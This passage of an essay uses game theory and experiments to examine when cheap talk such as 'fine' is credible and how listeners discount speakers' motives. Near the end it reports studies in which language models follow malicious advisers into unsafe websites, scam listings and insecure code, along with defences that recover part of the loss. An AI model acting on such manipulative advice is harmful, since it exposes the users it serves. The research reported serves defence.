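The rate probably also varies with age. In a poll of 5,012 people for Mind's *UK hiding behind a 'brave face' to avoid speaking about mental health* (2024), 72% of those aged 25 to 34 said they put on a brave face to avoid talking about their mental health, compared with 28% of those over 75. These are shares of people who ever do this, so they can't be used directly as values of f. But they suggest that a listener should trust "fine" more from someone over 75 than from someone aged 25 to 34, if the two are equally likely to be well.

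Mind also found that 32% of people answer "fine thanks" and 28% "not too bad". An American might take "not too bad" as a guarded answer, but in Britain it seems to be nearly as common as "fine". The poll doesn't show whether people use it more when something is wrong, and without knowing that, a listener can't learn anything from hearing it.

These surveys all rely on what people remember or imagine themselves saying, and the charities commissioned them to encourage people to talk more openly. A better study would record people's answers to "How are you?" on ordinary days and ask them privately, soon afterwards, how they really were. That would show how often people say "fine" when they are well, doing poorly or in dire trouble.

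## When cheap talk deserves belief

Much of what people tell each other is cheap talk, like the answer "fine", yet they learn a lot from it. Economists have worked out when cheap talk can convey information, and have proposed several tests for when a listener should take it at its accepted meaning.

### Why free words can inform at all

In Farrell and Rabin's example, Sally is applying to a company, Rayco. She knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco considers the two equally likely. Rayco has a demanding job that suits able people and an undemanding one that would bore them. In each cell, the first number is Sally's payoff and the second is Rayco's.

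| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If Rayco believes what Sally says about her ability, she has no reason to lie. A lie would have no direct consequence for her, but it would lead Rayco to put her in a job she dislikes.

Now suppose that the demanding job pays better and nobody checks performance closely, so that Sally would get 2 from it even if her ability were low. She would claim high ability in either case, so Rayco would learn nothing from the claim and would give her the undemanding job, which is the better choice when the odds are even. If her ability is high, she gets 0, and nothing she says can change that. She would need a signal that less able people find harder to send, such as a difficult qualification. Similarly, if gazelles could talk, fast and slow ones alike would tell every cheetah they were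 too fast to catch. A very high leap is more convincing because a weak gazelle can't manage it.

When one side's gain is always the other's loss, talk can't carry any information. *Relevance in Cooperation and Conflict* (Franke, de Jager and van Rooij, 2009) describes a game in which Alice sees the result of a coin toss, tells Bob something about it, and wins if he guesses wrong. She would lie if he believed her and tell the truth if he assumed the opposite of what she said, so he does best to ignore her.

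They then change the game so that a judge sometimes skips the toss and tells Alice that it is "share time". If Bob guesses this, both win, but if he confuses share time with a coin toss, both lose. He should believe Alice if she says that it is share time, because she would gain nothing by misleading him. He should still ignore anything she says about heads or tails.

Two people's interests can partly coincide even when one is threatening the other. A robber and his victim, for example, would both rather have the victim hand over the money than have a fight.

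A language wouldn't necessarily collapse if most statements in it were lies. Suppose rocks come in ten equally common colours, and people describe a rock truthfully 40% of the time and otherwise name one of the nine wrong colours at random. Most descriptions are false, yet hearing "red" raises the probability that the rock is red from 10% to 40%. Lies do more damage when the liars all favour one answer, as when Laplace's witness, who has staked money on the number 79, reports that 79 was drawn.

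Real speakers also have reputations. Franke and colleagues suggest that people gain status by giving useful information, because others notice and come back to them for more. People compete to speak, value good listeners and check whether speakers are accurate. This behaviour fits the status explanation better than the idea that sharing information is simply a favour, in which case we might expect speakers to resent people who listen and tell them nothing in return. The prospect of status gives speakers a reason to be truthful even when their immediate interests differ from the listener's.

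### How much a biased speaker can convey

Most conversations fall between the two extremes. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a speaker who wants to exaggerate, but only up to a point. Kartik's model of exaggeration uses the same set-up and adds a cost of lying.

The speaker again knows t, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The listener wants his action, a, to match t, and she wants it to be higher by b. In the standard example, their payoffs are

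Listener: −(a − t)²

Speaker: −(a − t − b)²

She might be a department head who knows how much money her project needs, and he might be the finance director who decides how much it gets. Let b be 0.1.

The speaker can't convey the exact figure. The listener would learn to subtract any exaggeration he expected, as in Kartik's model, but here exaggerating carries no direct penalty, so nothing would stop her from exaggerating more.

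She can still say something vaguer. Suppose that she says only whether t is below or above some boundary, c. If he hears "below", his best action is the middle of the lower range, c/2. If he hears "above", it is the middle of the upper range, (1 + c)/2. For this to be an equilibrium, a speaker exactly at the boundary must not care which she says. The action she wants, c + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two:

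c + 0.1 = ½ × (c/2 + (1 + c)/2)

This gives c = 0.3, so he chooses 0.15 when he hears "below 0.3" and 0.65 when he hears "above 0.3". A speaker at 0.25 would like him to choose 0.35. If she tells the truth, his choice will be 0.20 too low for her. The only exaggeration available would make it 0.30 too high, so she tells the truth.

She can't divide the range any more finely. The same condition applies at every boundary, so each group must be wider than the one below it by 4b, which here is 0.4. Three groups would have widths of w, w + 0.4 and w + 0.8. These add up to more than 1.2, but the whole range is only 1 wide.

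The next table shows the most informative equilibrium for different values of b. The last column gives the listener's average squared error as a share of what it would be if he heard nothing.

| Conflict (b) | Number of groups | Boundaries | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 | 73% |
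| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 100% |

As the conflict b grows, the speaker has to be vaguer, and once b reaches 0.25 she can't convey anything. High claims are also vaguer than low ones, because she is tempted to overstate the figure but never to understate it.

This hurts the speaker too. When b is 0.1, her average payoff is −0.041, but it would be −0.01 if she could commit to reporting the exact figure.

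Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this form under much more general assumptions. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist but showed that the theorem is correct.

The model doesn't determine which words the speaker uses. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey with the same title as the original paper, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) point out that everyone in the top group might claim to be at 1. Nearly all of them would be lying, but the listener would still understand them, just as the friends who swap "yes" and "no" understand each other.

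A true statement can also serve the listener worse than a false one would, which makes the true statement damaging in Sobel's terms. If t is 0.35, the true statement "above 0.3" leads him to choose 0.65. The false statement "below 0.3" would have led him to choose 0.15, which is closer to what he wants.

### When to take words at their accepted meaning

However closely the speaker's and listener's interests match, there is always another equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything the speaker says, as customers might ignore all praise from shop assistants. Even Sally and Rayco could be stuck in this equilibrium in the first version of their game.

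Farrell and Rabin find this absurd for people who share a language. In their view, a listener starts from the usual meaning and then asks, "Why would she want me to think that?" The blog post *iterated beer response* (2008) gives the example of "I owe you money," which is credible because a speaker wouldn't want you to believe it if it were false. A speaker would be happy for you to believe "You owe me money" whether or not it were true, so that claim isn't credible.

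Farrell and Rabin call a statement self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then. Sally's "my ability is high" passes this test in the first version of her game but fails when she wants the demanding job whatever her ability. "Fine" also fails if the woman who is about to lose her job wants her acquaintance to believe it whether or not it is true.

Farrell had proposed a more exact test, which compares being believed with what the speaker would otherwise get. Suppose that both sides expect a certain equilibrium, and the speaker unexpectedly makes some statement P. De Jaegher and van Rooij (2011), in *Game-theoretic pragmatics under conflicting and common interests*, set out the conditions formally. In simplified form, the listener should believe P if

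Payoff if believed > equilibrium payoff, for every speaker of whom P is true

Payoff if believed ≤ equilibrium payoff, for every speaker of whom P is false

An equilibrium fails the test if any such statement would upset it. The payoffs below come from Blume and colleagues and could describe an employee and her manager. The manager thinks she is as likely to be ready for promotion as not.

| Employee | Promote her | Dismiss her | Leave her where she is |
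|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Not ready | 1, 0 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

In the only equilibrium outcome, the manager leaves her in her current job whatever she says. Suppose she now says "I'm ready". If he believes her, she gets 3 instead of 2 when she is ready and 1 instead of 2 when she isn't, perhaps because she would struggle in the new job. Her statement passes Farrell's test, so he should promote her.

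But if every employee who is ready says so, the manager can infer that the silent ones aren't ready, and he would rather dismiss them. An unready employee would then get 1 by saying "I'm ready" and −1 by staying silent, so everyone would say it and the manager would have no reason to believe it. No equilibrium of this game passes Farrell's test.

Rabin later proposed a stricter test that accounts for this problem. Roughly, honest speakers must get their best possible outcome by being believed, and the listener's response must still be right after allowing for anyone else who might be tempted to say the same thing. Sally passes in the first version of her game, but the employee fails, because if unready employees also said "I'm ready", the manager would do better to leave everyone in place.

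Farrell's test also rejects the department head's equilibrium. If she said "above 0.63" and the finance director believed her, he would choose about 0.82. Only speakers above 0.63 would prefer this to 0.65, so he ought to believe the announcement, and the original equilibrium breaks down. Blume and colleagues note that Farrell's test rejects every equilibrium of such games whenever an informative one exists.

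They also describe a milder test by Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel, which rejects an equilibrium only if the speaker at the bottom would rather reveal herself. If the finance director ignores all talk, he chooses 0.5. A speaker at 0 wants 0.1, so she would rather he knew the truth and chose 0. In the equilibrium with two groups, she gets 0.15, which she prefers to 0. The milder test therefore rules out the uninformative equilibrium and keeps the informative one.

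The philosopher Robert Stalnaker linked credibility to Grice's account of meaning. He defined a statement as credible if some speakers would want the listener to believe it and it is true of all those speakers. Grice had contrasted showing a man a photograph of his wife's infidelity with drawing him a picture of it. The photograph is evidence whatever the person showing it intends, but the man learns from the drawing only if he recognizes what he is meant to believe. Cheap talk is like the drawing. Recognizing that Sally wants it to think she is able gives Rayco a reason to think so only if an unable Sally wouldn't want the same. That condition holds in the first version of the game but not in the second.

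Under Stalnaker's test, whether the employee's "I'm ready" is credible depends on what the manager would do if she said nothing. It is credible if he would leave her alone, but not if he would dismiss her. The two therefore need a shared understanding of what he will infer from her silence, as well as of what her words mean.

Franke and colleagues argue that judging credibility is part of pragmatics, because the listener reasons from the accepted meaning and the context, including the speaker's motives. On this view, Grice's pattern of inference is the special case in which the listener can assume the speaker is cooperative.

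### A promise the speaker would make either way

A speaker's statements about her own plans raise a further difficulty, because talking can change those plans. The game theorist Robert Aumann illustrated this in 1990 with two hunters, whom Farrell and Rabin call Artemis and Calliope. They can catch a stag only together, but either can catch rabbits alone. Artemis's payoff is listed first.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
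|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis tells Calliope, "I'll hunt stag." If she thinks Calliope believes her, she does best to keep her word, since she gets 9 by hunting stag and 8 by hunting rabbits. Farrell and Rabin call such a statement self-committing. But it isn't self-signalling, because even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, which raises her own payoff from 7 to 8. Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from the promise, since Artemis would make it either way.

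Calliope has good reason to be cautious, because hunting stag pays her more on average only if she is at least 87.5% sure that Artemis will do the same. Farrell and Rabin think Aumann's argument has merit but suspect that talking would help a good deal. If Artemis decided to hunt rabbits before speaking, her promise is no evidence that she will hunt stag. If she decides after speaking, the promise can give her a reason to keep it, provided she expects Calliope to trust her.

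A promise to work hard on a joint project can be even weaker. If each partner gains by slacking no matter what the other does, the speaker has no reason to keep her promise even if her partner believes it.

### People tell more truth than the theory predicts

Crawford and Sobel's model predicts that talk becomes less informative as the conflict of interest between speaker and listener grows, and that it conveys nothing once the conflict is large enough. Experiments generally find that talk does become less informative as the conflict grows, but that it still conveys some information when the model predicts it should convey none.

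In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) used a version of the problem with only five states: 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The speaker knew the state, and the listener chose an action from 1 to 9. The listener earned most by matching the state, while the speaker earned most if the action was higher than the state by d. In the most informative equilibrium, the correlation between the state and the action is 1 when d is 0.5, but falls to 0.87 when d is 1.2, 0.71 when d is 2 and 0 when d is 4.

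The correlations fell as d grew but stayed clearly above zero even when d was 4. The states in which speakers sent the message "5" show why.

| State | Before any message | After "5", when d is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 43.75% |
| 3 | 20% | 16.25% |
| 5 | 20% | 28.75% |
| 7 | 20% | 6.25% |
| 9 | 20% | 5% |

The message "5" was true less than a third of the time, but it was still informative, since the average state behind it was 3.25 rather than 5. Many speakers in state 1 wanted the listener to choose 5 and named that number. The best choice was 3, but a listener who took the message literally would have chosen 5, and so would one who ignored it.

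Listeners also trusted messages more than the theory predicts. Average earnings were close to the predicted ones, so this extra trust didn't clearly benefit anyone. Blume and colleagues describe a market experiment by Robert Forsythe and others in which credulity did harm. Sellers who knew an asset's quality could make claims about it at no cost, and buyers often believed exaggerated claims and bid too much.

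Another experiment in the survey used a game much like the one with the employee, but with a third kind of speaker. After at least 35 rounds, speakers in the position of the ready employee still always got their best outcome, although no equilibrium allows this. Some other speakers copied them, but too few to destroy the listeners' trust. Farrell's test predicts the success of the speakers being copied better than equilibrium does, even though the test identifies no stable outcome.

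One possible objection to the experiments is that people who can send only a number may exaggerate because they have no natural way to be vague. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, tested this with 74 people. The state was a whole number from −100 to 100, and speakers wanted an action 80 above the state in half of the rounds and 40 above it in the rest. Some speakers could send only a number, while others could type whatever they liked.

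If everyone had followed the most informative equilibrium, the correlation between state and action over all rounds would have been about 0.37. It was 0.47 when speakers sent numbers and 0.64 when they wrote free text, so ordinary language seems to widen the gap from the equilibrium prediction. Speakers gained more from free text than listeners did, mainly when the conflict of interest was large.

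### Honesty or limited foresight?

One explanation is that people dislike lying. Another is that they don't think as many steps ahead as an equilibrium requires. Cai and Wang developed the second idea, starting from speakers who tell the truth and listeners who believe them. A slightly more strategic speaker expects to be believed, so she adds d to the state. A listener who expects this subtracts d. A speaker who expects him to subtract d adds 2d, so when d is 4 she always says "9", which was by far the most common message. About 75% of participants consistently behaved like one of these types or like someone responding well to what others actually did.

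On this account, talk is informative because some people stop after a step or two of reasoning. The account also explains why earnings stayed close to the predictions. Players met at random, and speakers often exaggerated by more or less than their listeners subtracted. These mismatches offset the gains from the extra information.

Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) compared the explanations directly in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*. Their main game had the same structure as the employee's, with payoffs between 10 and 80.

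| What the speaker sees | Action X | Action Y | Action Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 80, 80 | 10, 10 | 50, 50 |
| Green | 30, 10 | 10, 80 | 50, 50 |

Theory predicts that listeners will always choose Z, but speakers again conveyed more information than it predicts. Players worked in pairs with someone in the same role, and their advice to each other revealed what they expected from the other side. In the great majority of cases where speakers told the truth, doing so was also the most profitable choice given those expectations.

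Concern for others seemed to matter little. Players knew whether a round counted towards the other side's pay, but this made no detectable difference to what they said. Their honesty in a separate task, where they reported private information and no other player was affected, also did little to predict whether they told the truth in the game.

This is good evidence that strategic thinking explains most of the excess, at least in games like these, but honesty may still play a part. Blume and colleagues report that Daniel Wood estimated the influence of honesty and limited reasoning in another experiment and found that both helped to explain people's choices, though limited reasoning mattered more. In an eye-tracking study, speakers' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, which could be a sign of guilt or of the effort of lying.

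If people tell the truth mainly because they don't think far enough ahead, experience should make them less truthful. The evidence is mixed. Cai and Wang found no clear change over 31 rounds. But when Minozzi and Woon had two speakers compete, exaggeration grew and communication gradually broke down.

Adults have had far more practice with "How are you?", so limited foresight seems unlikely to explain why about a quarter of people in the Time to Change survey didn't say they would answer "fine" while struggling. Some may dislike lying, but others may want help, which gives them good reason to tell a friend the truth.

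## How well listeners allow for a speaker's motives

In the cheap talk experiments, listeners trusted speakers more than theory predicts, even though they knew exactly what each speaker stood to gain. Outside the laboratory, listeners usually have to work this out themselves. Sperber and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that the major problem with what other people tell us is their interests and honesty rather than their competence, because their interests often overlap with ours but rarely match them exactly. Listeners therefore have to judge what a speaker gains by being believed and how much she cares about them.

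### Weighing a bonus against goodwill

Oktar, Sumers and colleagues (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, extend the Rational Speech Act model to a speaker who recommends something and may profit if the listener takes her advice. She values each action he could take at

λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's reward)

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, which runs from 0, where she cares only about herself, to 1, where she cares only about the listener. She imagines a naive listener who does what he is told, and her chance of making a recommendation is proportional to exp(α × the value she expects from it). The vigilant listener knows roughly what she stands to gain and how benevolent she is, and he uses Bayes' rule to infer his own reward from her advice.

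Suppose a listener is choosing between two credit cards and has no idea which is better for him. The better card is worth 1 to him and the other is worth 0. The speaker recommends the first card, and she gets a bonus only if he signs up for it. The table shows how confident he should be that the first card is better when α is 5.

| Speaker's bonus | Stranger (λ = 0.2) | Close friend (λ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
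| 0 | 73% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 94% |
| 1 | 51% | 89% |

When a stranger recommends a credit card to a man and gains nothing by it, the most likely reason is that the card suits him. If she earns a large bonus for recommending it, she has a reason to do so whether or not it suits him, so he learns almost nothing from her recommendation. Statisticians say that the bonus "explains away" the recommendation. The bonus matters less when the person earning it is a friend, who would hesitate to mislead him for money.

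In the first experiment, 626 American adults each considered one of three choices: a credit card, a house or a prescription. In the credit card version, the advice came from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who would receive a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. For each of the 16 combinations, participants rated how strongly they agreed that the card was a much better choice for them than other cards. They also rated how much each adviser cared about them and how welcome each bonus would be. Oktar and colleagues put these ratings into the model.

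Participants trusted an adviser less as the bonus grew, but the drop was smaller for advisers they considered benevolent. The model's predictions correlated with the 16 average answers at 0.96 for credit cards, 0.94 for houses and 0.99 for prescriptions. For individual participants, the median correlation was 0.74.

However, a much cruder rule, subtracting the size of the bonus from the adviser's goodwill, did about as well. It explained 31.9% of the variation in individual ratings, compared with 31.7% for the model. The model was better only at predicting how much each increase in the bonus would matter for each adviser. The first experiment therefore shows that people take both motives into account, but it can't show that they reason about why the adviser spoke.

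### When the speaker's gain is good news

The second experiment, with 555 people, separated the two explanations by linking the adviser's reward to the listener's. They would now split the referral bonus equally. Houses with high commissions had to sell quickly and came at a steep discount, and drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. Someone who always subtracts the bonus would still trust well-paid advisers less, but the model predicts that listeners will trust them more.

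It does so by changing what the listener believes before he hears any advice. If x is the speaker's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, the probability that the option is good for him becomes

(1 − ρ) × 0.5 + ρ × x

where ρ is how closely the two rewards go together. If ρ is 0.5 in the credit card example, his confidence after a stranger's recommendation rises with her bonus, from 48% to 57% and then 76%.

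Participants' ratings rose with the bonus too. The model's correlation with the average answers was 0.96 for all three decisions, while the subtraction rule's correlations ranged from −0.21 to −0.59. Adding the bonus instead of subtracting it would fit the second experiment well, but no single rule of this kind fits both experiments. People evidently adjust to how the rewards are connected, whether by full Bayesian reasoning or by switching between simple rules.

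It is less clear that they trusted the advice itself more. In the calculation above, a stranger's full bonus makes the card 75% likely to be the better one before she says anything, and her recommendation adds just one percentage point. A participant who would receive half of a $1,000 bonus has a good reason to prefer the card even if he ignores the recommendation. The prescriptions are a better test, because the patient learns something about the doctor's record from the payment but receives none of the money.

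In both experiments, the researchers also stated the adviser's reward plainly. In the second, they explained why the rewards were linked, corrected people who got this wrong, and excluded 83 who hadn't understood it. So the results describe listeners who know the speaker's motive.

### Weak arguments that backfire

A weak argument for a claim can make a listener believe the claim less. If a prosecutor calls a single witness who offers only circumstantial evidence, a juror may become more inclined to think the defendant is innocent. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) attributes it to the juror's expectation that the prosecutor would have used stronger evidence if she had any.

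Their speaker wants the listener to believe in a particular state, w*, which may differ from the true state, w. The value to her of saying u is

ln L0(w | u) + β × ln L0(w* | u)

The first term is the speaker's ordinary reward for informing a literal listener, and the second is her reward for persuading him. β is how much persuasion matters to her. She is the cooperative speaker of the basic model when β is zero, but as it grows large she picks the strongest evidence she has, so a listener can infer from weak evidence that she has nothing stronger.

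Barnett and colleagues tested this with a game they call the Stick Contest. Five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, are hidden from a judge, who has to decide whether their average length is above or below five inches. Two contestants can see all the sticks, and each shows the judge one. One contestant wins if the judge says "longer", and the other wins if the judge says "shorter".

A six-inch stick is longer than the midpoint, so taken at face value it favours "longer". The next table gives the probability that "longer" is right after the contestant who wants that verdict shows one stick. Assuming that each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches, and leaving out ties, the probability is 50% before any stick is shown.

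| Stick shown | If she picked it at random | If she always shows the longest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 58% | 3% |
| 7 inches | 66% | 21% |
| 8 inches | 73% | 51% |
| 9 inches | 79% | 74% |

If a speaker with five sticks always shows her longest, and that stick is six inches, none of the others is longer, so the average is almost certainly below five inches. Even an eight-inch stick is only weak evidence that the average is above five.

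The researchers first asked 723 people which stick each contestant would show from a set measuring 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches. About two thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence, and the rest expected something weaker. All the participants then acted as the judge and marked their beliefs on a scale with 50 in the middle. When a contestant showed weak evidence, the beliefs of those who had expected the strongest moved against that contestant, to an average of 34.7. The average for the others stayed near the middle, at 50.1.

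This fits the explanation well, because if people simply found weak arguments disappointing, there would be no reason for the two groups to differ. But it is a correlation, and people who expected weaker evidence may have differed in other ways, such as how much attention they paid. Barnett and colleagues' comparison with rival models was also close. The best version of their model scored −16.4, where lower is better, and a rival in which arguments must reach some minimum strength scored −13.3, but each score had a standard error of more than 9.

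Even the suspicious group could have been more suspicious. A judge who is certain that the contestant shows her longest stick should put "longer" at about 3% after seeing six inches, far below the group's 34.7. Some caution is reasonable, because a clever contestant might instead hold back her best evidence to appear neutral.

The same inference applies to reassurance. Suppose the acquaintance asks the woman who is about to lose her job how work is going, and she replies that the canteen has improved. If he thinks she wants to reassure him, he should wonder why she chose to mention the canteen, but if he thinks she is just making conversation, he can't infer anything about her job from her reply.

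### Selective truths

Speakers can mislead a listener by choosing what to report, whether in one statement or over many. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, give the example of an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully says that some patients improved but omits that most did not. In their simulations, credulous listeners, who assume the speaker wants to inform them, learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easy to persuade. Vigilant listeners, who allow for bias, took longer but recovered the truth more accurately, even from speakers who cared only about persuasion.

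An example shows why vigilance is slow. Suppose a drug helps either 70% or 30% of patients, and a listener considers the two rates equally likely. For each report, an investigator looks at three new patients and describes one. A neutral investigator chooses the patient at random, while a biased one chooses a patient who improved if any of the three did. The listener hears ten reports, seven about patients who improved and three about patients who didn't.

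If the listener knows that the investigator is neutral, he should be 97% confident that the drug is the good one. If he knows that she is biased, he should put the probability below 1%, because a biased investigator reports a failure only when all three patients failed to improve, which would almost never happen with the good drug. If he thinks she is equally likely to be neutral or biased, he should be about 50% confident after the ten reports.

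A credulous listener who hears a biased investigator's reports on a bad drug will become more confident that the drug is good as the reports accumulate. But needless suspicion is just as harmful, because a listener who mistook a neutral investigator for a biased one would reject a good drug. Vigilant listeners learn slowly partly because they have to learn about the speaker as well as the drug.

Historians have a rule of thumb for speakers who can stretch the truth but can't invent it. Baruch Halpern, a historian of the Bible, named it after Tiglath-Pileser, an Assyrian king whose annals describe the burning of a grain field as the conquest of the territory beyond it. The original audience knew enough about events to reject a pure invention, so each boast had to have some basis in fact. Halpern advises asking what the king must have done, at a minimum, to make the claim. Conradie, Manoorkar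 and colleagues (2026) turn this rule into a logical model in *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion*. For each true state, they list the states that the speaker could get away with declaring. A listener who knows these lists can work back from the speaker's declaration to the states that could have led to it.

A listener who applies the rule to "fine" asks how badly things could be going for someone who still says it. This leads to a version of gjm's point that "fine" rules out only the worst. But the listener has to know how far the speaker can stretch the truth, and a speaker who understands his reasoning may try to mislead him about that. He will also underrate anyone who states her achievements accurately.

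*Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in which false information changed readers' opinions no more than accurate but one-sided information did. A reader who checks only whether each statement is true would miss that relevant facts had been left out.

### What listeners make of silence

A speaker can also say nothing. Suppose that restaurants have hygiene scores from 1 to 5, all equally common, and each decides whether to display its own. If customers assume that a restaurant with no score on display is average, those with a 4 or 5 will display theirs. The restaurants that stay silent then average 2, so those with a 3 do better to display their scores too. Those with a 2 follow for the same reason. This leaves only restaurants with a 1 silent, so customers can infer their score. The listener reasons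 the same way about Kartik's speaker who declines to answer.

Real listeners are less suspicious of silence than theory predicts. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), using a laboratory game in which speakers could either reveal private information truthfully or withhold it. Speakers revealed favourable information and tended to withhold the rest. Listeners were not suspicious enough when speakers stayed silent, and speakers predicted this fairly accurately. Listeners did better when they repeatedly learned what silent speakers had withheld.

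People seem to prefer such evasions to lies. In *Deceptive Communication*, Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2025) let speakers deceive by telling a direct lie or by feigning ignorance, telling a selective truth or staying silent. Speakers used evasion more often than lies to deceive, even when they correctly believed that a lie would be more persuasive. The researchers' explanation is that speakers find a direct lie psychologically harder to tell, partly because of how it makes them look.

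This preference doesn't appear everywhere. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined 3,563 conversations in which a person or a language model tried to persuade someone to choose a particular answer. Human persuaders made false statements in 49% of their conversations and misleading ones in 25%. Persuaders misled without also saying something false in only 1.4% of all the conversations, possibly because the other person in an open conversation can keep asking until an evasion no longer works. The 1.4% figure is also uncertain, since the judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category.

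In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied speakers who choose which parts of a pool of evidence to disclose to a listener who can verify them. The theory's main qualitative predictions held in their experiment, so the failures with silence don't mean that strategic models of disclosure are generally wrong.

Outside the laboratory, it is often a mistake to assume the worst about silence. The restaurant argument works because customers know that every restaurant has a score and could display it at no cost. A woman who talks about her holiday and never mentions her job may be hiding bad news, or may have nothing to say about work. Her silence is stronger evidence of bad news if she usually talks about little besides work.

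### The same tests on language models

Several of the same researchers gave these problems to language models, which increasingly read sales pitches and advice on people's behalf. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with four advisers and four bonuses. GPT-4o's answers correlated at 0.91 with the rational model and 0.94 with people's answers, while those of three small models correlated with the rational model at only about 0.3 to 0.6. When the researchers showed GPT-4o and two other large models 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, the correlations with the rational model fell below 0.2. Telling the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations, but only to 0.31 at most. The correlations were generally lower for longer messages, which suggests that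 other details distracted the models from the motive.

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models on 24 tasks that involved avoiding dangerous websites, choosing among online listings that included a scam, and repairing unsafe code. Without advice, the models succeeded about 70% of the time. A malicious adviser reduced this by 41 percentage points, and a helpful one raised it by 20. The models followed harmful advice even though they could tell it from helpful advice. When asked to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, they gave harmful advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. A warning that the adviser might be manipulative recovered 18 points, and a separate procedure that rated each suggestion without showing the model the adviser's words recovered 36. Both remedies had a drawback like the one in Fang and colleagues' simulations,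 lowering success with a helpful adviser by 16 and 17 points.

### Noticing a motive

Shieber (2023), in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, doubts that people are vigilant in the way Sperber and colleagues suppose. More than fifty years of research in social psychology suggests that we are poor at detecting deception, honesty or competence in others. Shieber proposes that we pay more attention to a speaker's social status than to whether she is telling the truth.

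This conflicts with the experiments on bonuses and sticks only if vigilance means spotting individual lies. Participants in those experiments knew what the speaker stood to gain and had to decide how much to discount what she said, not whether she was lying. On average they did this sensibly, discounting more for larger bonuses, less for friends, and not at all when the bonus was good news for them too. People do worse when they have to notice for themselves what is missing, as when a speaker stays silent. Even knowing the motive isn't always enough, since a third of the judges in the Stick Contest didn't expect a contestant to present her strongest evidence, although they knew what she wanted.

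Listeners can also agree about what a speaker gains but disagree about her goodwill. In the credit card example, after a recommendation that earns the speaker the full bonus, a listener should be 89% confident if he sees her as a friend but only 51% confident if he sees her as a stranger. Oktar and colleagues suggest that political disagreement could grow this way, when both sides hear the same testimony but each assumes that the other side's speakers are selfish.

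Someone who asks "How are you?" gets little help in allowing for the speaker's motives. The woman's motive for saying "fine" is slight and nobody points it out, so her acquaintance may not think about it. The listeners in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment learned to distrust silence by repeatedly finding out what it concealed, but the acquaintance seldom finds out whether people who told him they were fine really were, so he has little chance to learn how far to discount the answer.

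## Can a convention everyone knows still deceive?

Most adults have probably said "fine" when they weren't, so they can guess that other people do it too. Taylor and gjm disagreed about whether this keeps a false "fine" from being deceptive. The answer depends partly on how many people know the custom and what they know about who else knows it.

Suppose again that 70% of people are well and always say "fine", and that 90% of the rest say it too. A listener who knows this should be 72% confident that someone who says "fine" is well, but one who takes the answer literally will be certain of it.

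The woman who is about to lose her job will still convince the few people who don't know about the custom. If everyone knows about it, she will convince nobody, and each listener will stay close to the 70% he started with. Making the custom common knowledge affects only what she and her acquaintance believe about each other, not these figures.

| What is true | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| He knows that "fine" is often false | He takes her answer at face value |
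| She knows that he knows | She expects him to take it at face value |
| He knows that she knows this | He suspects her of trying to fool him |
| She knows that he knows this | She worries that he suspects her |

If the custom were common knowledge, the table would never end. gjm can show that the woman isn't trying to fool her acquaintance without assuming common knowledge. Once she knows that he knows about the custom, she can't expect him to take her literally. She might still hope to reassure him a little, because if some people in trouble admit it, hearing "fine" makes even a listener who knows the custom more confident that the speaker is all right.

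The further levels affect how people behave. Suppose the acquaintance guesses that she is in trouble but doesn't want to help. If she isn't sure that he knows the custom, he can excuse himself by saying, "You told me you were fine." If the custom is common knowledge, that excuse is much weaker, because she knows that he had little reason to rely on her answer, and he knows that she knows.

*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* used four experiments to test whether people are sensitive to this difference. The experiments involved 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In one version, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, participants imagined being a baker who could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit or hot dog buns for a larger profit, but only if the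 butcher made hot dogs. The butcher did so only when the price was high enough.

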